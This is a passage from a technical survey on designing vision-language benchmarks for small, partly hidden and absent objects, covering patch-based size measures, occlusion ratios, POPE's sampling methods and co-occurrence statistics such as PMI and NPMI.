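tokens. For the 32-pixel mouse in the 640 by 480 photograph, an S of 1.5 requires 675 tokens. An encoder that produces 256 tokens cannot reach it without cropping. One of the architectural drawings, 11,236 pixels wide with 74-pixel symbols, would need about 35,000.

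Shi and colleagues tested complete vision-language models on printed symbols with crisp outlines, so their values of S should not be used as limits for photographs of mice or for encoders alone. The method of plotting recall against S, with the rest of the picture held constant, still applies.

### Evidence from the encoders

Tests of CLIP also show that small objects are harder, though few of them isolate size. In an early test, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*DetailCLIP*, 2022) used CLIP to search for photographs by object name in LVIS, which annotates COCO's photographs more thoroughly than COCO does. They then repeated the search on subsets that excluded images with large objects. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the first result was correct.

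| Largest object allowed, as share of image area | Recall at first result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.63% |
| 32% | 7.52% |
| 10% | 5.75% |
| 3.2% | 4.92% |
| 1% | 3.98% |

Performance fell by more than half. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so separate size bands would probably have differed even more. The absolute numbers mean little because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, LVIS has many missing labels, which cause correct results to be counted as errors. Photographs without any large object also differ from the rest in other ways.

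*MINER* (2026) uses separate bands. Each query names a rare object in a COCO photograph, and frozen CLIP-type encoders must retrieve that photograph.

| Object's share of image area | Queries | Right photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 1,343 | 41.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.5% | 2,353 | 41.7% |
| 0.5 to 1% | 1,027 | 43.5% |
| 1 to 2% | 887 | 48.9% |
| 2 to 5% | 984 | 53.8% |
| 5 to 10% | 491 | 66.4% |
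| Over 10% | 1,146 | 75.7% |

Below 1% of the image area, an object's size makes almost no difference, probably because the encoders barely register such small objects and find the photograph from the rest of the scene. An object covering 0.1% of the image spans about half the width of a patch in an encoder that divides the image into 256 patches. Searching with enlarged crops helped most for objects covering 2% to 5% of the image. It made no clear difference for the smallest objects, perhaps because crops covering 60% of the photograph enlarge them too little.

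In these tests, the photographs in different bands show different things. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *CIVET* by changing the size of the same object. They cut a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant out of COCO photographs and placed each one in every cell of a nine-by-nine grid, at full size and at a quarter of the area. CLIP had to choose among the three names. Its accuracy was 65% to 67% at full size and fell by 9 to 16 points at the smaller size, depending on the size of the whole picture. CLIP resizes every picture to 336 pixels, so the variation in the drop comes from small differences in resizing and roughly indicates how noisy the results are.

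The size test uses only three animals, with one cutout of each shown at two sizes. At the largest picture size, CLIP had an F1 of zero even on full-size elephants, so its results there depend almost entirely on the other two animals. Still, the same test provides good evidence for measuring size in tokens through its results for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that processes pictures at their original resolution. Its accuracy on the small animals was 28% with 336-pixel pictures, 58% with 672 and 88% with 1,344, although the animals covered the same share of the picture each time.

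The problem also affects features for separate regions of the image, not just the pooled embedding. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) reports object detection on COCO, which depends on these regional features. With CLIP's features, average precision was 35.6 for large objects, 28.2 for medium and 15.6 for small. After further training of the encoder, the scores rose to 44.6, 38.3 and 25.5, so the gap between large and small hardly changed. Part of this gap comes from locating objects rather than recognizing them, because an error of a few pixels in drawing the box matters more when the box is small.

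### Large, central and prominent objects

Position can matter as much as size. Chew and colleagues tested 17 CLIP-family models on photographs of one household object on, under or beside a table or chair. Each model chose among four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or a wrong answer. Objects on the furniture were usually near the centre of the picture, and those under or beside it were usually further out.

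| Model | Centre | Off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| SigLIP, 512 pixels | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 89.5% | 33.5% |

Every model did worse off-centre, by 17.5 to 56 points. Several scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have systematically scored a wrong description above the right one, probably the description that named only the furniture. This makes the result harder to apply to presence questions, because a model can score "a chair" above "a pot and a chair" and still score "a pot" higher for that picture than for one without a pot. An object under a table may also be partly hidden.

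Chew and colleagues therefore also made artificial pictures by placing small images of objects on textured backgrounds, in either the centre or the outer ring of a grid. The object images were one, three or five patches on a side, so this is close to testing an encoder at S = 1, 3 and 5. Accuracy rose with object size for both OpenCLIP models shown, but objects in the outer ring remained harder. They report these results only in a chart.

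The likely cause is pooling. In the examples that Chew and colleagues examined, the class token attended mostly to the centre of the picture, while patch tokens still attended to the objects near the edge. Drawing a red box around detected objects raised off-centre accuracy by 40 points for the EVA02 model in the table but lowered it by 10 points for CLIP ViT-B/32, so it is not a reliable fix.

CLIP tends to favour the most prominent object in an image, and prominence depends partly on size and position. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had CLIP score COCO photographs for all 80 categories. Its mean average precision was 36.9%, well below the 65.8% they would have expected from the accuracy of its single best guess per photograph. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the scoring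 method, which converted the scores into shares that add up to one. If a dog in the foreground takes most of the total, little is left for the frisbee, even if the encoder has registered both. A test of small objects should therefore score each object name separately.

Adding a language model can reduce the effect of size. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that CLIP was generally better at identifying parts of objects, such as a cat's eye or a horse's leg, when those parts were larger, while the LLaVA models built on CLIP did about equally well at every size. The language model may be using other information in the patch tokens, or its existing knowledge that cats have eyes.

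There is less evidence for newer encoders, and there do not seem to be published results for SigLIP 2 or DINOv3 on presence questions split by object size. The closest substitute is a comparison by Yang and colleagues, who connected the same SigLIP 2 encoder to the same language model at two input sizes. Going from 224 to 384 pixels raises S by 71%. The score on reading documents rose from 15.7 to 24.6, but the score on POPE, which consists of presence questions, rose only from 89.4 to 90.0. This small gain does not show that resolution hardly matters for detecting small objects, because POPE's questions are not selected for size and an older CLIP encoder at 224 pixels already scored 89.2, which left little room to improve. With another SigLIP 2 encoder, changing only the language model moved the POPE score by seven points.

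### A selection recipe

These results suggest a procedure for building the small-object part of a test. It is best to crop every photograph to a square before selecting objects, so that all encoders receive the same content and no later crop can remove an object. The builder should then recalculate the bounding boxes and drop any object that the crop cuts.

The next step is to sort the objects into size bands, each of which should cover a doubling in size. Several bands are more useful than a single limit because recall changes gradually with size. The bands can be set as fractions of the image's side length, which are the same for every encoder. Multiplying these fractions by the number of tokens an encoder has along that side gives S for that encoder.

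| Object's side / picture's side | In a 480-pixel square | S with 16 tokens per side | S with 32 tokens per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1/32 | Under 15 pixels | Under 0.5 | Under 1 |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 15 to 30 pixels | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 30 to 60 pixels | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 60 to 120 pixels | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
| Over 1/4 | Over 120 pixels | Over 4 | Over 8 |

The largest band provides easy cases for comparison. If two encoders have the same recall at the same S but different recall on the same photographs, the difference comes mostly from resolution. If recall still differs at equal S, one encoder uses its tokens better. The published data should include the size of every object, which MIOH does not provide, so that others can draw the bands differently. Where possible, the size should be that of the object's full outline, so that a large object with only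 a corner showing does not count as small.

The smallest size band needs a lower limit, which human viewers can set. Viewers should answer whether the object is present twice, first from a copy shrunk to the encoder's input size and then from the original photograph. If they cannot find the object in the original, the pair should leave the test. If they find it only in the original, a miss by the encoder shows that the input size is too small and is little evidence of the encoder's quality, so these pairs are worth keeping in a separate group. The viewers also need pictures without the object, or they will learn to answer yes every time.

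Each size band should have the same number of examples of each class, which means leaving out classes that are never small or never large. Otherwise, the smallest band would fill up with forks and tennis balls and the largest with buses and beds, and a difference between them might reflect the type of object rather than its size. Position should be balanced too. Photographers tend to put the main subject in the middle, so small objects will more often be near the edge, where CLIP models do worse anyway. Half of each band could come from the central part of the picture and half from the outer part. The number of other objects in the photographs should also be similar across bands.

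With ten classes, two positions and ten photographs for each combination, each band has 200 photographs, and five bands have 1,000. At a recall of 50%, the standard error for one band is about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop of 10 to 15 points between two bands, but each class has only 20 photographs per band, too few to compare classes within a band.

For a stricter comparison, the builder can start with photographs of a large, clearly visible mouse and shrink each whole photograph onto a plain canvas in several steps. This lowers S while keeping the same mouse in the same position within the same surroundings. The plain border makes these pictures unnatural, and the surroundings lose detail along with the mouse, so the pictures work better as a check on the main test than as a replacement for it.

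## Selecting present objects that are partly hidden

To select partly hidden objects, a test builder has to know how much of each object is covered, but the labels for most photographs don't include this.

### The occlusion ratio

The occlusion ratio is the share of an object's full outline that other things hide:

occlusion ratio = 1 − (visible area / full area)

*LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a test for robot-control models, uses an equivalent formula and takes the object's full area from a version of the scene without the obstruction. Photographs rarely come with such a version, so the full area has to come from an amodal mask, which, unlike an ordinary mask, includes the hidden part of the object.

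Suppose a mouse would cover 4,000 pixels in plain view, but a sheet of paper leaves only 2,400 of them visible. The occlusion ratio is 1 − 2,400/4,000 = 0.4. The sheet also reduces the mouse's side length, taken as the square root of its visible area, from 63 pixels to 49. If the encoder shrinks a 480-pixel photograph to 224 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches, S falls from 2.1 to 1.6.

The fair control is therefore a fully visible mouse of 2,400 pixels. Suppose a model's recall is 90% on fully visible mice of 4,000 pixels, 84% on fully visible mice of 2,400 pixels, and 70% on partly hidden mice with 2,400 pixels showing. Of the 20 points lost, 6 come from the smaller visible area and 14 from the hiding, which removes parts and breaks up the outline. The control isn't perfect, because the smaller mouse shows all its parts in less detail, while the partly hidden one shows only some parts but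 in full detail.

The edge of a photograph can also cut an object off. *SpatialMosaic* (2025) uses one ratio for the part of an object hidden behind other surfaces and another for the part outside the camera's view. A test of occlusion should separate these two cases, because CLIP models already do worse on objects away from the centre of the picture.

### Substitutes that mislead

Without amodal masks, test builders have tried to infer occlusion from ordinary labels. Min and colleagues, for example, filter by mask area, but a small mask may belong to a small object that is fully visible.

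Another substitute is the share of the bounding box that the mask fills. This share is low for a bicycle in full view, because the background shows through the frame and wheels. A pen 100 pixels long and 4 wide fills only about 7% of its box when it lies diagonally. The share can also be high for an object that is partly hidden. If a laptop covers the lower half of a book, the visible half is still a rectangle and fills its box completely.

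Overlap between bounding boxes has different problems as a measure of occlusion. *COCO-OLAC* (Wei, Wang and Bhalerao, 2024) criticises dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a mouse's 4,000-pixel box lies entirely inside a sheet of paper's 40,000-pixel box, the result is 0.1 whether the mouse is under the paper or on top of it. The result also depends heavily on the size of the paper, which has little to do with how much of the mouse is hidden.

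Even experimenters who place the cover themselves may not know the occlusion ratio. In *Readout is not Recovery* (2026), a patch covers a set share of the object's bounding box. If an object fills half its box, a patch covering 40% of the box could hide between 0% and 80% of the object, depending on the shapes of the object and patch and where the patch lands.

### Three sources of hidden objects

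| Source | What it offers | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs with amodal masks | Real obstructions and a ratio for each object | People have to guess the hidden outline, and the sets are small |
| Natural photographs sorted by overlap or split masks | Real obstructions, selected automatically | Often no reliable ratio, and the sorting makes errors |
| Pasted or generated obstructions | A known ratio, and the same object with and without cover | Unnatural edges or positions, and an extra object in the picture |

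Human amodal labels are the best starting point for natural photographs, but there aren't many. *HiScene* (2025) lists 13,000 amodal annotations on 2,500 images for Amodal COCO and 650 objects in 200 images for BSDS-A. The validation set of COCOA-cls has 3,799 objects, 1,881 of them occluded, according to *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026). The test set of KINS has 50,894 occluded objects, but its images are street scenes, which aren't useful for testing objects such as computer mice.

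The hidden outline can also be ambiguous. If a wall hides everything below a person's shoulders, the full area depends on whether that person is sitting or standing.

Wei and colleagues estimated by eye how much of the objects was hidden in 35,000 COCO images. They labeled each image by its most hidden object (not hidden, up to 50% hidden, or more than 50% hidden). The validation set has 1,134 images in the lowest group, 2,075 in the middle and 1,791 in the highest. These labels aren't enough to select hard positives because they apply to whole images, and a photograph in the highest group may contain both a mostly hidden chair and a fully visible mouse.

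Wei and colleagues found that segmentation got worse as the level rose. Mask2Former's panoptic quality, which measures both finding and outlining regions, fell from 56.8 to 53.3 and then 46.7. They take this to confirm their labels. However, the score for background regions such as sky and road also fell, from 45.8 to 39.7, so the images at the highest level may be more crowded and harder in general.

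Automatic sorting avoids most of the manual work. Zhan, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *A Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection*, trained a model to complete the masks of partly hidden objects and ran it on COCO. If an umbrella's completed mask extended into the visible area of a person, but the person's completed mask did not extend into the visible area of the umbrella, the umbrella was probably behind. They accepted this order only if a depth-estimation model also placed the umbrella further away.

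This produced Occluded COCO, with 5,550 partly hidden objects whose visible area is in one piece. Separated COCO contains another 3,522 objects, whose masks are in several pieces. A split mask is good evidence that something is in front of the object, but it isn't good evidence that much of the object is hidden, since a thin chair leg in front of a cat can split the cat's mask while covering only a few percent of the cat.

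A standard detector, Mask R-CNN with a small Swin encoder, found 58.8% of the objects in Occluded COCO and 31.9% of those in Separated COCO. An object counted as found only if the predicted and labelled masks overlapped by more than 75% of their combined area. A detector that recognised a cat behind a chair leg but outlined only the part on one side would fail this test, so these figures probably understate recall on questions about whether an object is present.

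The completed masks could also supply an approximate occlusion ratio, but they are least accurate for heavily hidden objects, which matter most here. Yun and Yang (2026), in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, compared completed masks with human-annotated masks on Amodal COCO. The overlap for their own method was 92.4% on lightly hidden objects and 75.1% on heavily hidden ones. For pix2gestalt, an earlier method, it fell from 85.9% to 64.8%.

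If the object's full mask is available, pasting an obstruction onto a clear photograph gives a much more exact ratio of hidden to total area. It also lets the test builder hide more of the object in steps. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) did this with a black rectangle inside the object's bounding box, for a model that estimates which way an object faces.

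| Share of the box covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

Most of the drop in score occurs after half the box is covered, so a test limited to light occlusion would not have shown it. The kind of cover also affects the score. On OccludedPASCAL3D+, an existing set of images of partly hidden objects, the same model still scored 63.0% at the level labelled 60% to 80% occlusion.

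### Real and pasted obstructions compared

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, tested image classifiers on images with real and pasted obstructions. They cropped about 88,000 pictures of objects in 23 classes from video frames in which annotators had marked each object as fully visible, up to 50% hidden, or more than 50% hidden. They trained the classifiers only on fully visible objects. Twenty people also classified pictures from a smaller set of 552, which excluded blurred pictures and small objects.

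| Accuracy on the smaller set | Unhidden | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Swin-B, a transformer from 2021, scored within three points of human accuracy even on the most hidden objects. Each occlusion level has only 184 pictures, which gives a standard error of about three points when accuracy is near 80%, so this gap could be due to chance. The human average also leaves out the two weakest participants.

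In general, the classifiers that did best on fully visible objects also did best on partly hidden ones. Kassaw and colleagues concluded that none of the models had a special advantage under occlusion.

In their pictures, the object in front can belong to the same class as the hidden one. If a zebra stands in front of another zebra, a classifier can output "zebra" without detecting the one behind. Any presence test has the same problem if another object of that class appears anywhere in the photograph, so the hidden object must be the only one of its class.

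Video labels can cause another problem, because annotators may know what a hidden object is from other frames. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) moved a cartoon ape behind leaf-like triangles. In sequences where the triangles covered about 90% of the ape in a frame, the roughly 26 frames together showed 84% of it. If a test uses still frames from video, people should therefore confirm that they can recognise the object from the still alone.

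Kassaw and colleagues made the pasted version by covering unoccluded objects with boxes of plain colour, noise or texture, or with objects cut out of COCO images. The next table uses their full test set.

| Model | Unhidden | Real, up to 50% | White box, up to 50% | Cut-out object, up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 74.4% | 58.7% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 41.1% | 37.6% |
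| Swin-B | 89.1% | 75.1% | 88.3% | 85.5% |

They judged pasted obstructions a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking models, because a statistical test showed that the two sets of rankings agreed far more than expected by chance. But rankings can agree overall and still be badly wrong for one model, as they were for ViT-B, which came eighth of 14 on real obstructions covering up to half the object and last with every kind of pasted cover.

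The size of the drop is even less transferable. Swin-B lost 14 points with real obstructions and less than one with white boxes. Some of this difference probably comes from the photographs, since the white-box test used the same objects with and without the boxes, while the naturally hidden objects were different ones in different scenes. Without a matched control, the 14 points can't all be attributed to occlusion.

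### Solid and scattered cover in tests of encoders

Two objects with the same occlusion ratio can differ greatly in difficulty. When paper covers one end of a mouse, many patches are unaffected, but foliage or falling snow can affect every patch. If small dots cover 30% of the pixels at random, a patch of 14 by 14 pixels has almost no chance of being completely uncovered (0.7¹⁹⁶).

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, measured this with encoders from the CLIP family. They had about 50 photographs of each of 18 kinds of vehicle, and covered each test picture with grey in steps of 5%, from 0% to 100%. The cover was either solid, such as a set of vertical bars, or scattered, such as imitation rain and snow. With one encoder, PE-Core-L, accuracy was 81.0% on clear pictures. At about 80% cover, it had lost 21.6 points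 with bars and 60.2 with rain.

To compare whole curves, they divided the average accuracy over all levels of cover by the accuracy without cover:

robustness = (mean accuracy from 0% to 100% cover) / (accuracy at 0% cover)

| Encoder | Clear pictures | Snow | Rain | Sliding cover | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 72.2% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 74.8% | 54.5% |
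| PE-Core-L | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| PE-Core-G | 88.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 83.7% |

The first two encoders are equally accurate on clear pictures, but the Vision Transformer is much more robust to snow and rain than the older convolutional design. Comparisons between encoders with different clear-picture accuracy are less reliable because the formula favours weak models. Guessing among 18 classes gives 5.6%, which is 16% of ViT-B/16's clear-picture accuracy but only 6% of PE-Core-G's. The cover percentages measure how much of the whole picture is covered, not how much of the vehicle, so they are not occlusion ratios.

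The way a tester reads the encoder's output can also change the result. Van Woerden and colleagues trained a linear probe for another encoder, CLIPA-L, on 16 photographs per class. On clear pictures the probe scored 84.0%, while text comparison scored 55.6%, but with 30% snow the probe fell to 43.1%, below text comparison at 49.1%. A probe trained on so few pictures, none of them covered in this way, can therefore make an encoder seem less robust than it is.

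Kassaw and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared Swin with people. Covering parts of the image with scattered squares up to 4 pixels wide reduced Swin's performance much more than people's, but with 16-pixel squares the difference was small. Swin's patches are typically 4 pixels wide, so Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small obstructions contaminate the patches, while larger ones often leave whole patches clean. Only five people took part, each classifying 50 images.

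In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) ran the widest recent test of frozen encoders with real obstructions. They tested 31 encoders from ten families, including CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, on 20,042 real pictures of 125 objects. They compared each picture's patch tokens with those of 162 computer-generated views of the same object and checked whether the most similar views showed it from the right angle. They cropped each picture around the visible part of the object and resized it, which reduces the effect of occlusion on the visible part's size.

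Across pictures grouped by the share of the object that was visible, DINOv2's score dropped the least between fully visible objects and those less than 25% visible. The scores of BEiT and an ordinary supervised Vision Transformer dropped the most. DeiT III's scores hardly changed, but only because they were low at every level of visibility (0.53 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

This is good evidence that the choice of encoder matters under heavy occlusion, but weaker evidence about presence questions, because the task gave the object's identity and required matching its angle. An encoder could fail to capture the angle of a half-covered mouse and still identify it as a mouse.

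*Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* reports results closer to detection. Replacing the encoder in a video segmentation system raised average precision on heavily hidden objects by 2.3 points with a base-sized encoder and 5.9 points with a large one. The new encoders also did better at lighter levels of occlusion, so the gain may not be specific to occlusion.

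### Recognising a hidden object and reasoning about it

A model can recognise a half-covered mouse from its visible half without registering that anything covers it. Questions about what is in front of the mouse, or what its hidden half looks like, test a different ability. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents O-Bench, a benchmark for vision-language models that contains only questions of this kind.

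The researchers built the pictures in layers so that they could measure each obstruction exactly and still make it plausible in the scene. They began with 20,000 objects in natural photographs that a depth model had judged unobstructed, and left out any cut off by the edge of the picture. GPT-4o suggested an object that might appear in the scene, and an image generator produced it on a transparent background. A program pasted it at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o picked the most natural result.

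Two rounds of this process produced 40,000 pictures. People then removed those with blurred edges, implausible sizes or positions, unintended obstructions, or a target too hidden to recognise, leaving only 1,365 (3.4%). Everything outside the pasted object is unchanged from the original photograph, and the full mask and hidden appearance are known.

The benchmark has 4,588 multiple-choice questions in five tasks. Liu and colleagues tested 22 models, and three volunteers answered 500 questions each. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best model overall, the best open model and the volunteers.

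| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Molmo 72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 50.0 | 84.5 | 63.2 | 97.0 |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50.0 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 96.7 |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25.0 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 91.3 |
| Questions that need the hidden part and the context | 25.0 | 51.1 | 45.1 | 84.0 |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25.0 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 79.0 |
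| **Average** | **35.0** | **62.2** | **51.6** | **89.6** |

The gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance, but the models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores do not describe models from late 2026. The tasks were also harder when more of the object was hidden. On average, the 22 models chose the right description 57.3% of the time when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% of the time when at least 40% was.

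None of these scores measures recall on hard positives. The questions name the object, and the builders removed pictures in which it was too hidden to recognise. A model that wrongly answers "no" to "Is the bottle partially occluded?" may still have recognised the bottle. Most models gave too many of these wrong "no" answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but some models may also treat an object as fully visible when only a few percent of it is hidden.

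The drop in the description task is similarly ambiguous. The wrong options differ mainly in the hidden part, so covering more of the object removes the evidence needed to choose between the options, even if the object is still easy to name.

The language model also affects the scores. Liu and colleagues tested three models with and without extended reasoning, which raised each model's average by about five points, presumably without changing the encoder. The 38B version of InternVL3 scored 5.2 points higher than the 14B version, but both its encoder and its language model are larger, so the gain can't be credited to either one.

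### Choosing cases and controls

A presence test could reuse O-Bench's layered method with simpler questions. For a mouse, the builder would start with a clear photograph and make four versions of it:

| Version | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | Recall on the unhidden mouse |
| Original shrunk onto a plain canvas | A control for the smaller visible area |
| Paper pasted beside the mouse | A control for adding an object |
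| Paper pasted over part of the mouse | The hard positive |

For an occlusion ratio of 0.4, the second version should be √0.6, or about 77%, of the original's side length, which reduces the mouse's area from 4,000 pixels to 2,400. The third version is needed because CLIP tends to favour prominent objects, so a large sheet of paper could lower the score for "mouse" even without touching the mouse. Pasting the same paper onto a similar desk without a mouse also helps. If a model outputs yes as often for that image as for the covered mouse, it is probably relying on the desk.

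Pasted pictures cannot replace natural ones, because ViT-B and Swin-B responded so differently to them. For the natural pictures, the test builder can take objects with human-annotated amodal masks and match each one to a fully visible object of the same class, with a similar visible area, position and number of surrounding objects. Occlusion bands of 0.1 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 would show where recall begins to fall. Solid and scattered obstructions need separate scores.

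Above 0.75 occlusion, people should first confirm that the visible part is enough to identify the object. The number of labeled objects limits how finely the results can be divided. The COCOA-cls validation set has 1,881 occluded objects across COCO's 80 categories, an average of about 24 per class, or eight per class in each band if they were evenly distributed. With 200 hidden objects and 200 controls in a band, a difference between 84% and 70% has a standard error of about four points. That is precise enough to compare results for the whole band, but there are too few objects to do the same for individual classes.

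## Selecting absent objects by how often things appear together

An absent object has no size or outline to measure, so test builders have to use other photographs to work out which absent objects a scene suggests. They usually count how often objects appear together.

### How POPE chooses absent objects

The common method comes from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked four vision-language models to describe COCO photographs and examined the objects the descriptions wrongly included. On average, 42% to 55% of these objects belonged to the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 classes. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of them belonged to the ten classes that appear most often with dining tables. The two lists probably overlap, because common objects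 appear often with almost everything, so these figures cannot separate the effect of an object's frequency from the effect of its association with the scene.

POPE turns the observation into a procedure:

1. Take 500 random photographs from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects.
2. For each photograph, pick three of the labelled objects. The correct answer for these is yes.
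3. List the classes that the photograph's labels do not include.
4. Pick three classes from that list. Random sampling takes any three, popular sampling takes the three most frequent in the whole dataset, and adversarial sampling takes the three that appear most often with the objects in the photograph.
5. Put each of the six names into the question "Is there a … in the image?"

Each sampling gives 3,000 questions, half of them about absent objects. The paper's description of adversarial sampling does not specify how to combine the counts when a photograph contains several objects, and this can change the questions considerably. Suppose 10,000 photographs show a person and a chair, and 1,300 show a keyboard and a mouse. If the builder adds the counts, a photograph of a person using a keyboard will produce a question about a chair before one about a mouse.

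Since half the questions are about present objects, a false positive rate can be recovered from the published accuracy and recall:

false positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original test, had 74.37% accuracy and 93.33% recall with adversarial sampling, which gives a false positive rate of 44.6%. Three of the other models answered yes to at least 95% of the questions under every sampling method, so their scores contain almost no information about the choice of objects. The table adds LLaVA-1.5, tested in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026), and three models tested in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025). All numbers are percentages.

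| Model | Recall | False positives, random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 83 | 27.0 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 94 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 12.1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93 | 4.0 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
| Ovis2-8B | 86 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 80 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

In every row, popular sampling alone accounts for at least about half of the rise from random to adversarial. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from asking about common objects, regardless of what the photograph shows. Neuhaus and Hein also found more objects that annotators had missed among the popular and adversarial questions than among the random ones, so some of the extra false positives are correct answers scored against wrong labels.

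Frequency does not always make an absent object harder to rule out, though. In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) applied the same three samplings to questions that included objects outside COCO's list, such as a fence. LLaVA's accuracy on object questions was 80.9% with random sampling, 84.6% with popular and 74.6% with adversarial. InstructBLIP's was 85.8%, 85.2% and 75.2%. Both models still did worst with adversarial sampling, which picks objects that usually accompany those in the photograph. Popular sampling may have been no harder than random because the most common objects on a longer list include large ones that are easy to rule out.

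### POPE scores in 2026

The accuracy gap between the sampling methods has narrowed since 2023. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models on all 9,000 questions. The table gives their accuracy in percent alongside InstructBLIP's original scores.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (2023) | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 92.1 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
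| DeepEyes-7B without zooming | 89.5 | 88.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepEyes-7B with zooming | 92.1 | 85.5 | 81.8 |

Qwen3-VL-2B lost 4.5 points between random and adversarial sampling, while InstructBLIP lost 14.4. If Qwen3-VL-2B's recall was the same under both sampling methods, its drop corresponds to about nine more false positives for every 100 absent objects.

DeepEyes can enlarge part of an image before answering, which raised its accuracy with random sampling but lowered it by 5.5 points with adversarial sampling. Ding and Zhang observe that an enlarged view tends to lead to reports of absent objects, while a view of the whole image leads to missed small objects. A method that helps with small hard positives can therefore reduce accuracy on hard negatives, and a test must include both to show this trade-off.

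Ding and Zhang's own system, which combines the answers of two models, scored 96.8% with random sampling and 93.7% with adversarial sampling on corrected labels, so little room for improvement remains on POPE. There do not seem to be published results broken down by sampling method for the leading closed models of late 2026.

### Conditional probability, PMI and NPMI

One of MIOH's filters uses the co-occurrence probability P(A|B), the share of images containing B that also contain A. For a photograph with a single object, this probability ranks the absent objects in the same order as raw counts of joint appearances. Its weakness is that it can be high merely because A is common everywhere.

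Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the probability of A when B is present with the probability of A overall:

PMI(A, B) = ln [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))] = ln [P(A|B) / P(A)]

It is zero if the two objects appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less. PMI has no fixed upper limit, and it can be very large for rare objects. Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides by the largest value that PMI could reach for a pair that appears together that often:

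NPMI(A, B) = PMI(A, B) / [−ln P(A and B)]

This gives 1 for two objects that only appear together, 0 for two that appear independently of each other, and −1, as a limit, for two that never appear together.

Take an invented collection of 100,000 images. A keyboard appears in 2,000 of them, a mouse in 1,800 and a person in 60,000. There are 1,300 images with a keyboard and a mouse, and 900 with a keyboard and a person. For the mouse:

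P(mouse|keyboard) = 1,300 / 2,000 = 0.65

PMI = ln (0.65 / 0.018) = 3.59

NPMI = 3.59 / (−ln 0.013) = 3.59 / 4.34 = 0.83

For the person:

P(person|keyboard) = 900 / 2,000 = 0.45

PMI = ln (0.45 / 0.60) = −0.29

NPMI = −0.29 / (−ln 0.009) = −0.29 / 4.71 = −0.06

A person appears in 60% of all images but in 45% of those with a keyboard, so a person is slightly less likely when a keyboard is present. Adding a printer and a trackball to the same collection shows how the three measures can produce different rankings.

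| Absent object | Images with it | Images with it and a keyboard | Conditional probability | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1,800 | 1,300 | 0.65 | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| Person | 60,000 | 900 | 0.45 | −0.29 | −0.06 |
| Printer | 500 | 300 | 0.15 | 3.40 | 0.59 |
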